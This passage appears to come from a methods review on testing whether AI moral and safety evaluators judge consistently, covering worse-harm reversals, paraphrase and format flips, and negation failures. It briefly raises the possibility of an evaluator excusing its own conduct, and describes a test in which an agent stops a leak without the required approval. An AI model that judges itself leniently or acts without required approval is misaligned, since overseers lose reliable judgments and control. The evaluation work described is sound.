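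The largest drop can also be compared with the noise floor. If the evaluator's rating of the same deletion moves by half a point between runs, the drop of 0.5 in the first ladder is not evidence of incoherence. A dummy ladder, which repeats the same case five times, shows how many reversed pairs the evaluator produces when the cases don't differ in severity.

### How people respond to a larger harm

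People sometimes condemn a larger harm less than a smaller one. In *The Scope-Severity Paradox*, Nordgren and McDonnell (2011) asked people about a financial adviser who had cheated his clients. According to Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox*, the 60 participants considered the crime significantly less serious when it had 30 victims than when it had three. The Kellogg School of Management (2010) reports that those who read about fewer victims also recommended a longer jail sentence.

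The researchers attribute the paradox to a few victims being easier to picture than many. When asked to describe one of the victims, people who had read about three victims listed roughly three more traits than people who had read about 30. Making the victims individually identifiable removed the paradox, but people then recommended the same punishment whatever the number of victims, not a harsher one for more victims.

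Nordgren and McDonnell also examined 136 jury verdicts in American poisoning cases from 2000 to 2009 and found higher punitive damages where the defendant's negligence had harmed fewer people. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because real cases also differ in other ways, such as how reckless the defendant was.

The dentist story produced a similar result with 127 new participants. Average support for sanctions, meaning a lawsuit and the suspension of the dentist's licence, was 5.72 with one patient, 3.23 with three and 4.15 with ten. The difference between three and ten could be chance. But the total compensation implied by the same participants' answers rose with the harm, as it should. On average, they thought each patient should get at least $2,562 when there was one, $981 when there were three and $1,444 when there were ten, which gives totals of about $2,600, $2,900 and $14,400.

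The 91-participant follow-up with the financial adviser removed the problem that harming one person was easier to avoid. Ratings still averaged 6.34 with one client and 5.63 with five. However, the ratings combined how hurt each client was, how far the adviser had broken each client's trust and how guilty he should feel. A person can think that each of five victims suffers a little less and still think the whole act is worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people feel less sympathy for a victim who is one of several than that they consider a larger crime less wrong.

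In the dentist and adviser experiments, each participant read only one version, so none of them gave contradictory answers. Those who read about ten patients may have rated the dentist against others who let down many people. An evaluator's standard could shift in the same way when it rates each case in a fresh conversation, but the tester can attribute both ratings to one model.

When people judge two offences together, they usually rank them correctly but may shrink the gap if they judge the worse one first. In *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, Geiser, Silver and Small asked 1,168 people how severely to punish the comedian Louis C.K. and the film producer Harvey Weinstein for sexual misconduct, treating Weinstein's as the worse case. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who judged Louis C.K. first gave him 4.9 and Weinstein 7.8, a gap of 2.9. People who judged Weinstein first gave him 7.6 and Louis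 C.K. 5.5, a gap of 2.1. The share who gave both men the same punishment was 6% in the first group and 17% in the second.

The same thing happened with pairs much closer to strict dominance, such as a knife attack on one elderly person and a knife attack on two. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports the full set of seven experiments, with 6,075 Americans, and proposes that people fear appearing to excuse the lesser offence. In a further experiment by Geiser and colleagues, people answered "equal" more often when asked which of two offences deserved *less* punishment than when asked which deserved *more*. So a tester who wants people to confirm that a pair is properly ordered should ask which case is worse. A tester who has an evaluator rate both cases in one conversation should try both orders, in case models respond as people do.

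The effect of amount also depends on the kind of offence. Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, compared harms with offences against purity, such as using heroin or building on sacred ground. They varied the amount equally in both, for example from punching one person to punching 20, and from touching one corpse inappropriately to touching 20. Among 177 participants, the larger amount added 14.6 points to wrongness ratings for harms on a scale from 0 to 100, and 4.2 points to those for purity offences. When another 81 people rated both versions of every act, the differences were 12.0 and 2.9 points.

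Rottman and Young argue that people think of impurity as contamination, for which a trace is enough. On that view, people who rate small and large purity offences almost equally have noticed the amount but think it matters little. These near-ties can easily reverse. The difference of 2.9 points had a standard deviation of 7.1 across participants, so a fair number probably rated the smaller purity offences slightly worse overall, perhaps only because a slider is hard to place exactly. An evaluator's reversals on purity offences are therefore more likely to be noise than its reversals on violence, and a tester should report the two separately.

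Some experiments on amount could not have found a reversal. Tan, Anderson and Basu, in *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, asked 210 people about pairs such as two thieves, one of whom stole 410 cans of food in a year and the other 520. Participants rated how much more blameworthy the thief who stole more was, from 1 for "equally" to 7 for "much more", so they could not answer that this thief was less to blame. The average was 2.65, compared with 3.33 for how much more praiseworthy the donor who gave more was. The scale suits a study of how strongly amount affects praise and blame, but asking an evaluator "How much worse was the second case?" would have the same limitation.

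The human results complicate using people's ratings as an answer key, because the key itself can violate monotonicity when different people rate each case. A key built from the dentist story would give postponing ten patients a lower score than postponing one. An evaluator would then have to depart from the key, and lose marks for accuracy, to pass the worse-harm check.

### Bail for a worse criminal record

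Fluri and colleagues ran a direct test on GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023. They used the records of 1,560 criminal suspects, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a program that scores suspects' risk of reoffending. For each suspect they wrote five variants with a lighter record and five with a heavier one. Each variant changed one or two features, chosen from the current charge and the numbers of earlier crimes, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours, and kept details such as age and sex the same. The model had to reason about each suspect and then answer whether to grant bail.

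Adding an earlier crime to a case produces a new case that strictly dominates the original. Replacing a charge of petty theft with a charge of murder does not produce strict dominance, because the murder does not contain the theft, but hardly anyone would dispute that the murder is worse.

At a temperature of zero, the model's answer moved in the wrong direction on at least one variant for 78 of the 1,560 suspects, or 5%. The answer on bail changed from "no" to "yes" with a worse record for only three of them, and from "yes" to "no" with a lighter record for another seven. The other 68 cases involve replies that were undecided or left the matter to the judge, although the prompt required a yes or a no. Counting "undecided" as milder than "no" is reasonable if it means that the case is close, but not if it means that the model was declining to answer.

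Each suspect also had ten chances to produce a violation. If each of the 78 suspects with a violation produced only one, violations made up 0.5% of the 15,600 comparisons. At a temperature of 0.5, the number of suspects with a violation fell to 21, and only two of these were full reversals between "yes" and "no". Full reversals this rare could come from ordinary variation between runs. Fluri and colleagues nevertheless consider it unacceptable for a system that people use to treat even one defendant better for committing more crimes.

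Fluri and colleagues found many more violations when the answers were numbers. They asked 50 forecasting questions, each covering five years between 2025 and 2040. One asked how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by each year, a total that can't fall. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%, and their average violation scores, measured as (1 − ρ)/2, were 0.23 and 0.11. The researchers suggest that bail was easier because a handful of facts described each suspect, so the model could apply a simple rule. Yes-or-no answers also tie most of the time, which leaves less room for reversals. For both reasons, the low rate for bail may not carry over to numerical ratings of moral stories told in ordinary prose.

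### Harmful replies and empty promises

More recent studies have tested whether language models rank harmful texts correctly, but the texts differ in more than the amount of harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests judges that decide whether a model has complied with a harmful request. For each request, it includes four harmful replies and eight harmless ones. Three of the harmless replies refuse, warn or redirect the user, three are irrelevant, and two are useless, either repeating the request or promising help without giving any. A judge gets full marks for a request only if it scores every harmful reply above every harmless one.

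With four widely used judging prompts, GPT-4o got overall marks between 0.51 and 0.75 out of 1. It nearly always scored harmful replies above refusals. Its main weakness was the empty promise, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after it. Each empty promise was compared with four harmful replies. The judge got 1 for scoring it below all four, 0.5 for tying it with the lowest-scored one, and 0 for scoring it above any of them. With the prompt from an attack method called PAIR, GPT-4o averaged 0.086, so it must have scored the empty promise above at least one harmful reply for at least 83% of the requests.

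The prompt from JailbreakBench, a test set, explicitly counts agreement without harmful content as safe, so an empty promise should not score highly just because the model sounds willing. GPT-4o still gave such replies an average of 0.961 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). When a user asked how to steal a neighbour's puppy, a reply that described real methods scored 0.667 and an empty promise scored 1.000. Each score is the mean of three yes-or-no verdicts, so the reversal depends on a single run in which the judge called the real instructions safe. The high average for empty promises is much stronger evidence of a problem than this one example.

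A simple count of the words that a reply shares with a known harmful reply scored 0.823, higher than every judge. The known harmful reply served as something like an answer key, which the judges did not have. The best dedicated classifier scored 0.613.

In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had pairs of students rank three small models' replies to 984 prompts by harmfulness, then gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B the same task. On an overlap measure from 0 to 1, the large models' agreement with the students was 0.53 to 0.60, and their agreement with each other was 0.70 to 0.79. Two experts also ranked the replies to 85 of the prompts. Overlap with the experts' rankings was 0.66 for the students and 0.44 to 0.57 for the large models.

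These figures measure agreement with people, and a model could rank every reply differently from the students without contradicting itself. One of the study's examples comes closer to a test of monotonicity. Asked how to rob someone, one small model described only the setting for a robbery, while others gave details such as how to approach the victim. Llama rated the description of the setting as the most harmful. This apparent reversal does not establish a violation of monotonicity, because the replies were written independently and the more detailed ones do not simply contain the vaguer one.

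### Rating steps out of order

The newest of these studies used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models answer ten survey questions about each of 5,990 social media comments, most of them on a five-step scale. The questions run from mild matters, such as whether a comment is disrespectful, to whether it calls for violence or genocide. The researchers analysed the answers with a Rasch model, a statistical model that separates the influence of the comment, the question and the rater:

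log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

Here pₖ is the probability that the rater chooses step k, where higher steps mean more hateful. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much hatefulness the question requires, α is how much the rater requires, and τₖ is the threshold between step k − 1 and step k. The thresholds should rise with k, since "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree".

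For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were in no consistent order. Disordered thresholds mean that at least one middle step is never the most likely answer, not that the models rated worse comments as milder. For example, a question might have three steps, 0, 1 and 2, and thresholds of 1 and −1, which are in the wrong order. If x is θ − δ − α, the average answer rises from 0.32 to 1 to 1.68 as x goes from −1 to 0 to 1, but the probability of the middle step never exceeds 16%. In a Rasch model the average answer always rises with θ, whatever the order of the thresholds, so this part of the analysis can't show whether the models ever rated worse comments as milder.

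The order of the comments is better evidence, and it favors the models. A scale built only from the models' answers ranked the comments much like one built from people's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Human raters did not use the steps as intended either, so the survey's five answers about genocide had already been merged into two.

Sachdeva and Boudol also found that the models agreed well with each other on the violence question even though its steps were disordered, so agreement between evaluators does not show that a scale works. If an evaluator hardly ever uses the middle of a scale for the gravest harms, a fall from 5 to 4 may be weak evidence about severity. Merging the steps that do not work before counting reversals would avoid counting such falls as violations.

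## Whether restating a case changes the verdict

The restatement check is fair only if the two descriptions are morally the same. This is hard to guarantee, because rewriting a story tends to change more than the writer intended.

### How close two descriptions have to be

A tester can restate a case by changing its wording, its narrator or the required answer format. For each change, the tester should ask whether a careful person could reasonably judge the two versions differently. If so, two different verdicts may both be correct.

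| What changes | Example | Could a careful person judge differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Deleted a colleague's files" becomes "erased files that belonged to a colleague" | Rarely, if the new words keep every fact and add no emphasis |
| Narrator | The agent's own report becomes the colleague's complaint, or an outsider's account | Often, unless the prompt says that the account is true |
| Answer format | "Yes or no?" becomes "(A) yes or (B) no?", or the evaluator has to explain before it answers | Rarely, if the options mean the same |

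Changing the narrator is the least safe way to restate a case because it changes the evidence, even when the events described stay the same. If the agent writes "I thought the files were leftovers", the reader has to decide whether to believe the agent. If an outsider writes "The agent thought the files were leftovers", the reader will probably take this as a fact. Adding "Assume that everything in this description is true" removes most of the difference.

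A new format can also change a careful person's answer, since having to explain a verdict before giving it may help them notice something they would have missed. But unless the new format changes what the options mean, the correct answer stays the same, so if the two verdicts differ, at least one is wrong. The meaning does change when, for example, a tester replaces a term with one that is only roughly its opposite.

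### Small edits and paraphrases

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried all three kinds of change on their Reddit dilemmas, posted in the first three months of 2025. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each dilemma and could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven variants of every post, and the four models gave about 129,000 verdicts on these variants. Three of the variants were small edits that removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant sentence.

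| Model | Verdicts flipped by small edits | Published noise floor | Comparable noise floor | Verdicts flipped by a new point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 30.2% |
| All four | 7.5% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 24.3% |

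Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the 7.5% is largely within the noise floor, but their noise floor is too high for this comparison, which favors the models. It is the share of dilemmas on which three runs disagreed, whereas their flip rate compares one run on the edited post with the most common verdict of those three runs. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time and a different one 10% of the time. Three runs will then disagree 27% of the time, but a fourth run on the same post will differ from the majority only about 12% of the time.

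If a model switches between two verdicts, the published noise floor is 1.5 to 3 times too high for this comparison. The "comparable" column corrects for this. After the correction, small edits changed more verdicts than chance would for every model except perhaps DeepSeek V3, but only by a few percentage points.

Some of these flips may have been reasonable. Two reviewers checked 100 of the variants and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. But one reported unintended changes in 19 variants and the other in 8, and their published rate of agreement implies that they flagged only one variant in common. Adding a sentence about the warm weather to a post about a relationship overturned the verdicts of at least three of the four models, which is a clear violation. Removing the narrator's age, height and weight from a discussion of body image also overturned at least three verdicts,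 but a reader might well want to know those details.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found that newer models were much more consistent. Madur tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, each with reasoning on and off, on 100 scenarios that included ten pairs of paraphrases. Every model gave both versions the same yes-or-no verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs. Qwen3.5 did so for all ten in both modes, while Claude and DeepSeek did so for all ten without reasoning and nine with it. Madur therefore rejects the hypothesis that rewording flips verdicts, and suggests that current models are much more robust than earlier ones.

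Ten pairs are far too few to support this. A model that flips its verdict on a quarter of all paraphrases would still agree on at least nine of ten pairs 24% of the time. Even a perfect score only rules out, with 95% confidence, a true flip rate above about 26%. The older models flipped 7.5% of the time under small edits, and a model with that flip rate would agree on nine or ten pairs 83% of the time, so these results would look much the same if nothing had improved. Testing ten combinations of model and mode doesn't help much, because they all judged the same ten pairs. Measuring a flip rate of 7.5% to within three percentage points takes about 300 pairs.

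The scenarios were also fairly easy. With reasoning off, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100, and a model rarely changes its verdict on a clear case.

An earlier paper, *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), measured consistency without using verdicts. It took 10,000 moral questions, had a model write five paraphrases of each, and scored 11 models on how similar in meaning their free-text answers were. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest at 0.681, and GPT-4 scored 0.641. These scores don't show how often a verdict flips, because two answers that both condemn a lie for different reasons may score as less alike than "Lying was fine here" and "Lying was not fine here". The scores also correlated at only 0.56 with people's judgments of whether the answers were equivalent. The formula as printed cannot give scores that rise from 0 to 1 as answers become more alike, so it needs checking against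 the published code before reuse.

### A new narrator, or a new question

Changing the point of view in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than noise could explain. The experiment's design casts doubt on their interpretation that the verdicts are sensitive to who is telling the story.

One version retold the post in the third person, calling the writer "the main person", and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the original's first person, and only removed references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" It still flipped 21.3%, so most of the effect appeared without a change of narrator.

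Both versions changed the question. For the original posts, the prompt named the forum, "Am I the Asshole", asked whether the writer was "the asshole", and offered the forum's own labels, such as "Not the Asshole". For the rewritten posts, it offered labels such as "At fault" and "Not at fault". These aren't equivalent, since someone can be at fault for a minor mistake without being an asshole. Naming the forum may also have pushed the models towards the forum's usual verdicts, which tend to favour the person who posts.

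The six-percentage-point gap between the two versions is a better estimate of the effect of third-person narration, although their prompts also differed slightly. Judging the original posts with the new labels would have shown how much the question alone affects the verdict.

The third-person versions sometimes lost facts as well. In one post, the narrator's "ex" had given away "his old gaming chair" and told the narrator to keep it after they broke up. The retelling called the ex "their partner" and left out his sex. At least three of the four models changed their verdict. The prompt for these versions also specified neutral language, which would remove any signs of anger or regret that a careful reader might use.

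Having the other party tell the story tests the narrator's influence more directly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases from this forum when each side's perspective was presented first-hand or in an opposing framing. An evaluator that believes whoever is speaking will affirm both sides even if it always judges the facts it has accepted correctly.

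Six other variants added a claim to the post, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Other people's opinions, or a history of similar behaviour, could be evidence about what happened, so these variants are not restatements. They flipped 10.8% of verdicts, less than half the rate for the new points of view, even though changing the point of view was not supposed to add information. This also suggests that the change of question caused many of the flips under the new points of view.

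The added claims did not always help the narrator. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. When the variant replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models changed their verdict from no one being at fault to him being at fault.

Some flips among the five verdicts may be less serious because they don't change whether the narrator is to blame. Across all eleven variants, 58% of flips did change this, and the rest were smaller moves, such as from blaming only the narrator to blaming everyone. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen2.5, so two models with similar flip rates can differ greatly in how often a user would get the opposite answer. Flips were also more common on dilemmas where a model's verdicts already varied between runs.

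### Formats and option labels

The purest restatements keep the story the same and change only how the evaluator is asked to answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried this on 100 unedited posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, the text a developer sets before a conversation begins, changed 22.5%. For GPT-4.1, the move changed 39%, about ten times its published noise floor.

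They conclude that the format matters more than any of their changes to the stories, but the two sets of posts differed. They chose the 100 posts so that GPT-4.1's original verdicts were split equally between blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone and no one. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. The smaller set therefore has a larger share of cases whose verdicts change easily, so its 22% isn't comparable with the 7.5% for small edits.

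A third format gave the model only the post and let it reply freely. This appeared to change 55% of verdicts, but another model had to sort the free replies into the five categories. On a sample of 59 replies, the sorting model agreed with the two human readers 48% and 56% of the time, while the readers agreed with each other 68% of the time. Much of the 55% could therefore be sorting error.

Extended reasoning barely reduced the effect of format. On a larger sample that also included edited posts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict across the three structured formats 67.8% of the time without it and 69.2% with it.

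Oh and Demberg made an even smaller change, replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". In their dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must kill one of two groups. They tested four open models on 50,000 dilemmas each. For comparison, they also used clear cases, in which one option killed people and the other spared them.

| Model | Answers changed by new labels | Correct on clear cases, "Case 1" and "Case 2" | Correct on clear cases, "(A)" and "(B)" |
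|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 91% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 90% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 98% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 99.7% | 98% |

Llama 2 nearly always answered "(B)" when it gave a usable answer, even on the clear cases, so it wasn't judging the dilemmas. The other three models could use both sets of labels, and the labels affected their answers mainly when the choice was difficult.

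Chance may explain part of this. Oh and Demberg used a temperature of 0.6 and did not repeat the original prompt on these dilemmas. Just putting a pair of vertical bars between the instructions and the cases changed 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers. If that was all random variation, about half of the model's 20% change could be random too.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason about moral dilemmas, but some of the dilemmas may have been ties. An evaluator that rates two options equally but has to name one can name the other next time without contradicting itself. The paper's own breakdown of dilemmas in which the options differed in only one respect gives this reading some support. Llama 3.1 70B's answer varied across the prompts for an average of 16% of the choices between people and pets, but 70% of the choices between men and women. A model that treats sex as irrelevant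 has no reason to prefer either group, so differences between the prompts could determine its answer.

When a model has no preference between two options, a bias toward one label can look like a moral preference. In the earlier experiment that Oh and Demberg set out to replicate, "Case 1" was the option that saved the pets about three times as often as the one that saved the people. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to value pets over people. Oh and Demberg fixed this by giving each kind of victim an equal chance of appearing under either label. Anyone who asks an evaluator to choose between options should do the same.

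### Rewording the fact that matters most

Restating a case is one of the few coherence checks available for a dedicated classifier. Fluri and colleagues trained a small language model to decide whether a legal case, given as a list of facts, contained a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase one fact in each of 500 cases and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed.

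When Fluri and colleagues paraphrased a fact chosen at random, the classifier's verdict was very stable, flipping only where its original probability was already close to 50%. They then paraphrased the fact to which the classifier's final attention layer gave the most weight. (Attention is how such models combine information from different parts of a text.) 50% of the "no violation" verdicts became "violation", while 7% of the "violation" verdicts flipped the other way. If the paraphrases had only added random noise, the two rates might have been closer. Fluri and colleagues describe the difference as a strong bias towards finding violations, but the experiment doesn't identify its cause.

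Random rewording can miss such a weakness because it usually changes something unimportant. Suppose a case has 20 facts, the verdict depends on one of them, and rewording that fact flips the verdict half the time. Rewording one randomly chosen fact will then flip the verdict in only 2.5% of tests. Similar weaknesses may exist despite the low flip rates for small edits to Reddit posts, particularly since Gemini's instructions were to leave anything important unchanged.

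Testers usually can't see a commercial model's attention weights, but they can paraphrase each fact in turn and report the worst result for each case alongside the average. They should compare that worst result with the worst from an equal number of runs on the unchanged wording, because an evaluator run 20 times on the same case will sometimes change its verdict by chance. The 50% figure comes from one small classifier from 2023 and is weak evidence of the rates for current safety classifiers.

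### The same act by a different agent

Changing who performed an act can change the case as well as the wording. Suppose an evaluator reads three versions of the deleted-files case. In one, the evaluator itself deleted the files, in another a different AI model did, and in the third a human employee did. Whether the verdicts should match depends on what the evaluator can infer from who deleted the files.

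An employee may have permission to clear the disk when an AI agent does not. An AI agent that can search every backup in a few seconds has less excuse for not looking than a person who would need an afternoon. Someone who thinks an AI system can't deserve blame could also coherently call the deletion equally wrong in all three versions and blame only the employee. A tester should therefore state what each agent was allowed to do, what it knew and how easily it could have checked, and ask whether the act was permissible rather than who deserves blame.

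A developer may also have good reason to worry more about the AI agent, because the same model could be deleting files in thousands of other offices. That makes the problem more urgent to fix, but it does not make this particular deletion more wrong.

If an evaluator and another model have the same permission, knowledge and ability, the evaluator seems to have no good reason to judge its own act differently from the other model's. The evaluator might know more about its own reasons, but the tester can remove this advantage by stating the agent's reasons in every version and asking in a fresh conversation. A more lenient verdict on its own act would then be a violation under any moral standard that treats agents impartially.

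A sentence such as "You deleted the files" may prompt a model to apologise out of conversational habit, which could make it seem harsher on itself. A tester can check for this by swapping the labels, telling the evaluator that another model's act was its own and that its own act was another model's. If the verdict changes with the label, the evaluator is reacting to what it has been told. If the verdict depends on which model actually acted, regardless of the label, the evaluator may be recognising its own style.

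The experiments above offer only indirect evidence on whether an evaluator goes easier on itself than on another model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not let Gemini judge the variants it had written, because earlier research had found that models tend to favour their own text, but favouring one's own text is different from excusing one's own conduct. Madur varied details such as the nationality, religion or occupation of the people in ten scenarios, with three versions of each. Verdicts differed between versions in one to three of the ten scenarios when the models did not use reasoning, and in one scenario for each model when they did. Some of the details, such as a criminal record, could be morally relevant, and ten scenarios are again very few. Every agent in that comparison was also human, so no model judged its own conduct or another model's.

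## What a contradiction shows about the evaluator's reasoning

Suppose an evaluator answers "no" when asked whether deleting the colleague's files was wrong, and "no" again when asked whether it was acceptable, although the prompt defined "acceptable" as "not wrong". At least one answer is mistaken. It is tempting to conclude that the evaluator never judged the deletion at all and only reacted to the words. The argument for something like that conclusion has three premises:

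- The two questions ask about a single judgment, so correct answers to them fit together.
- An evaluator guided only by the case would give answers that fit together.
- This evaluator's answers do not fit together.
- Therefore, something other than the case affects its answers.

### Testing the premises

Two questions that look alike may concern different judgments. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, had three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters reason as deontologists (who judge acts by rules), utilitarians (by consequences) or virtue ethicists (by character). Each model answered three questions about the same scenario from the same stance. Gemini-based agents and human annotators then translated the replies into formal logic and checked pairs of them for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the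 stance and the scenario.

The 78% is weak evidence that the models contradicted themselves about a single judgment. The three questions in each set were designed to raise slightly different moral tensions, so different answers could sometimes both be right. The translation may also have created contradictions by dropping a qualification. Nokhiz and colleagues still conclude that systems this incoherent cannot reliably align with human values.

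An evaluator guided only by the case would not contradict itself across opposite wordings or restatements, because the case stays the same. It could still fail the worse-harm check, where the tester changes the case. For example, it might rate a fraud with 30 victims as milder than one with three because a crowd is harder to picture, which is one explanation of why people do so. A reversal on this check can therefore come from bad moral weighing alone, without any influence from outside the case.

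A single pair of runs can't establish the third premise in a useful sense. If conflicts are no more frequent than the noise floor, the "something other than the case" may just be chance.

Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion is modest, because a small outside influence can cause frequent contradictions. Suppose an evaluator's judgments s are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, and it has a habit b of −0.10. In 25% of cases, it will be more likely than not to answer "no" to each question. But differences between the cases still account for 84% of the variation in its support for "wrong", and the wording for only 16%.

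### Seven explanations

The table lists seven explanations for a contradiction. Several can be true of the same evaluator.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Identical questions produce conflicts just as often, and signed deviations average out to zero | Repeat each question word for word |
| Answer habit | The deviation has the same sign on unrelated cases | Replace "yes" and "no" with letters and vary their order |
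| Failure to process the negation | Adding "not" leaves the answer unchanged, especially when the evaluator is confident | Compare "not wrong" with a defined opposite that contains no "not" |
| A reasonable second reading | The verdicts conflict but the explanations agree | Define the terms, offer a third answer and read the whole reply |
| A close case | Verdicts flip only where support is near 0.5, and complement sums stay near 1 | Have the evaluator rate each case separately, then see where the flips occur |
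| Reliance on a surface cue | The verdict follows one morally irrelevant feature, in the same direction across cases | Add and remove that feature in otherwise unrelated cases |
| No settled judgment | Some answers about a case do not help to predict the others | Ask many kinds of question and predict the answers held back |

The size of the deviation at different levels of confidence helps distinguish these explanations. Suppose the tester asks whether "The deletion was wrong" is true, and then whether "The deletion was not wrong" is true. An evaluator that ignores "not" answers "yes" with the same probability p both times, so the two probabilities sum to 2p and the deviation from 1 is 2p − 1. The deviation is +0.8 when p is 0.9, zero when p is 0.5 and −0.8 when p is 0.1. A bias toward answering "no" instead makes the deviation negative at every level of confidence, and it can shift the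 answers most when the evaluator is undecided.

In a close case, an evaluator with no other influences would give 0.5 to both a statement and its complement, so the probabilities would add up to 1. Its written verdicts could still conflict, because something arbitrary has to break the tie. Closeness makes it easier for a small habit or a chance fluctuation to reverse the verdict, but it can't by itself explain a complement sum of 0.8.

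The tester should measure confidence with p or a separate rating rather than s, because s would make an evaluator that ignores "not" look undecided about everything.

Many of the moral results, including Huang's on opposite wordings, are consistent with a habit or some other small influence changing the verdict in close cases. In the Reddit experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 between how much a model's verdicts varied across repeated runs and how often changes to the post flipped them. That leaves at least half of the variation in flips unexplained. The correlations also don't separate the effect of close cases from that of a generally erratic model, since either can make verdicts vary between runs.

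### Repeating the answer when the question gains a "not"

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relation to confidence on factual questions. The study compared answers to pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" It used 105,048 examples built from six existing test sets covering factual knowledge, logical reasoning and questions about images. Each original question had four negated versions, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

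When the eight models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Gemma 3 27B, a much older open model, had the lowest rate, 37%, so general ability doesn't guarantee good handling of negation. When models changed their answer, the new one was of the right type (another city, for example) 87% to 98% of the time.

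In the six open models, repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. One might expect the reverse, because someone who is sure that the capital is Madrid knows which city to avoid. Repetition was also more common when the original answer was the one the model gave most often to negated questions.

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, in three steps:

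1. They traced how the word "not" affects the final answer. It shifts the model's internal state in a similar direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases.
2. They identified the components that respond to the shift. Some retrieve the original answer less strongly, others strengthen the general category ("a city"), and others promote a favourite member of that category, such as Paris. The favourite depends little on which answer the model has to exclude.
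3. They compared successes with failures. One component that helps to retrieve the answer normally directs 36% of its attention to words such as "Spain". In successful cases this fell to 9%, but in failures it fell only from 38% to 17%.

On this account, the model weakens the original answer instead of working out what to exclude, and repeats the original answer if it doesn't weaken it enough. The paper contrasts this with evidence that people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to rule out.

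Artificially strengthening the selected components changed the answer in 42% of the failed cases. This supports the account, but most answers stayed the same, so these components are not the whole explanation. Training Gemma 3 12B to shift its preferences further when it was more confident raised the share of changed answers from 47% to 85% on test sets outside the training data.

Some of the repetition may also be a sensible response to a strange question. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has countless correct answers, so a reader might suspect that "not" is a typing error and answer the question the writer probably meant. A reader who is certain that the capital is Madrid may be more likely to do this, so repetition would also rise with confidence under this explanation. The researchers checked that the negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but such questions can still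 look like mistakes. Telling the model that the wording is deliberate would test this explanation.

Failure to process "not" can't explain most of the contradictions in moral verdicts. Huang's questions replaced "approve" with "oppose" and contained no negation, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tended to answer "no" to both. An evaluator that overlooked "not" would also answer "yes" when asked whether a clearly wrong act is wrong and "yes" when asked whether it is not wrong, which a general preference for "no" would not produce. But the factual results are a good reason not to build a moral check entirely out of "wrong" and "not wrong", since a failure there may reflect the evaluator's handling of grammar more than its ethical reasoning.

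### When the wording decides the verdict

When a paraphrase nearly reverses a verdict rate, random variation and close cases become much less plausible explanations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models in three simulated jobs. An agent monitoring a chemical plant had to decide whether to stop a leak without the approval its instructions required. A second agent had to decide whether to recommend a costlier plan to a confused elderly customer, and a third had to decide whether to answer a customer's question about data policies or just send a link.

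Each scenario had five paraphrases and five levels of seriousness, with 100 runs for every combination. At a single level of seriousness, changing only the paraphrase changed how often a model took the action by as much as 99 percentage points. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, because if five identical prompts were run 100 times each with a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest rates would typically be about 12 points apart.

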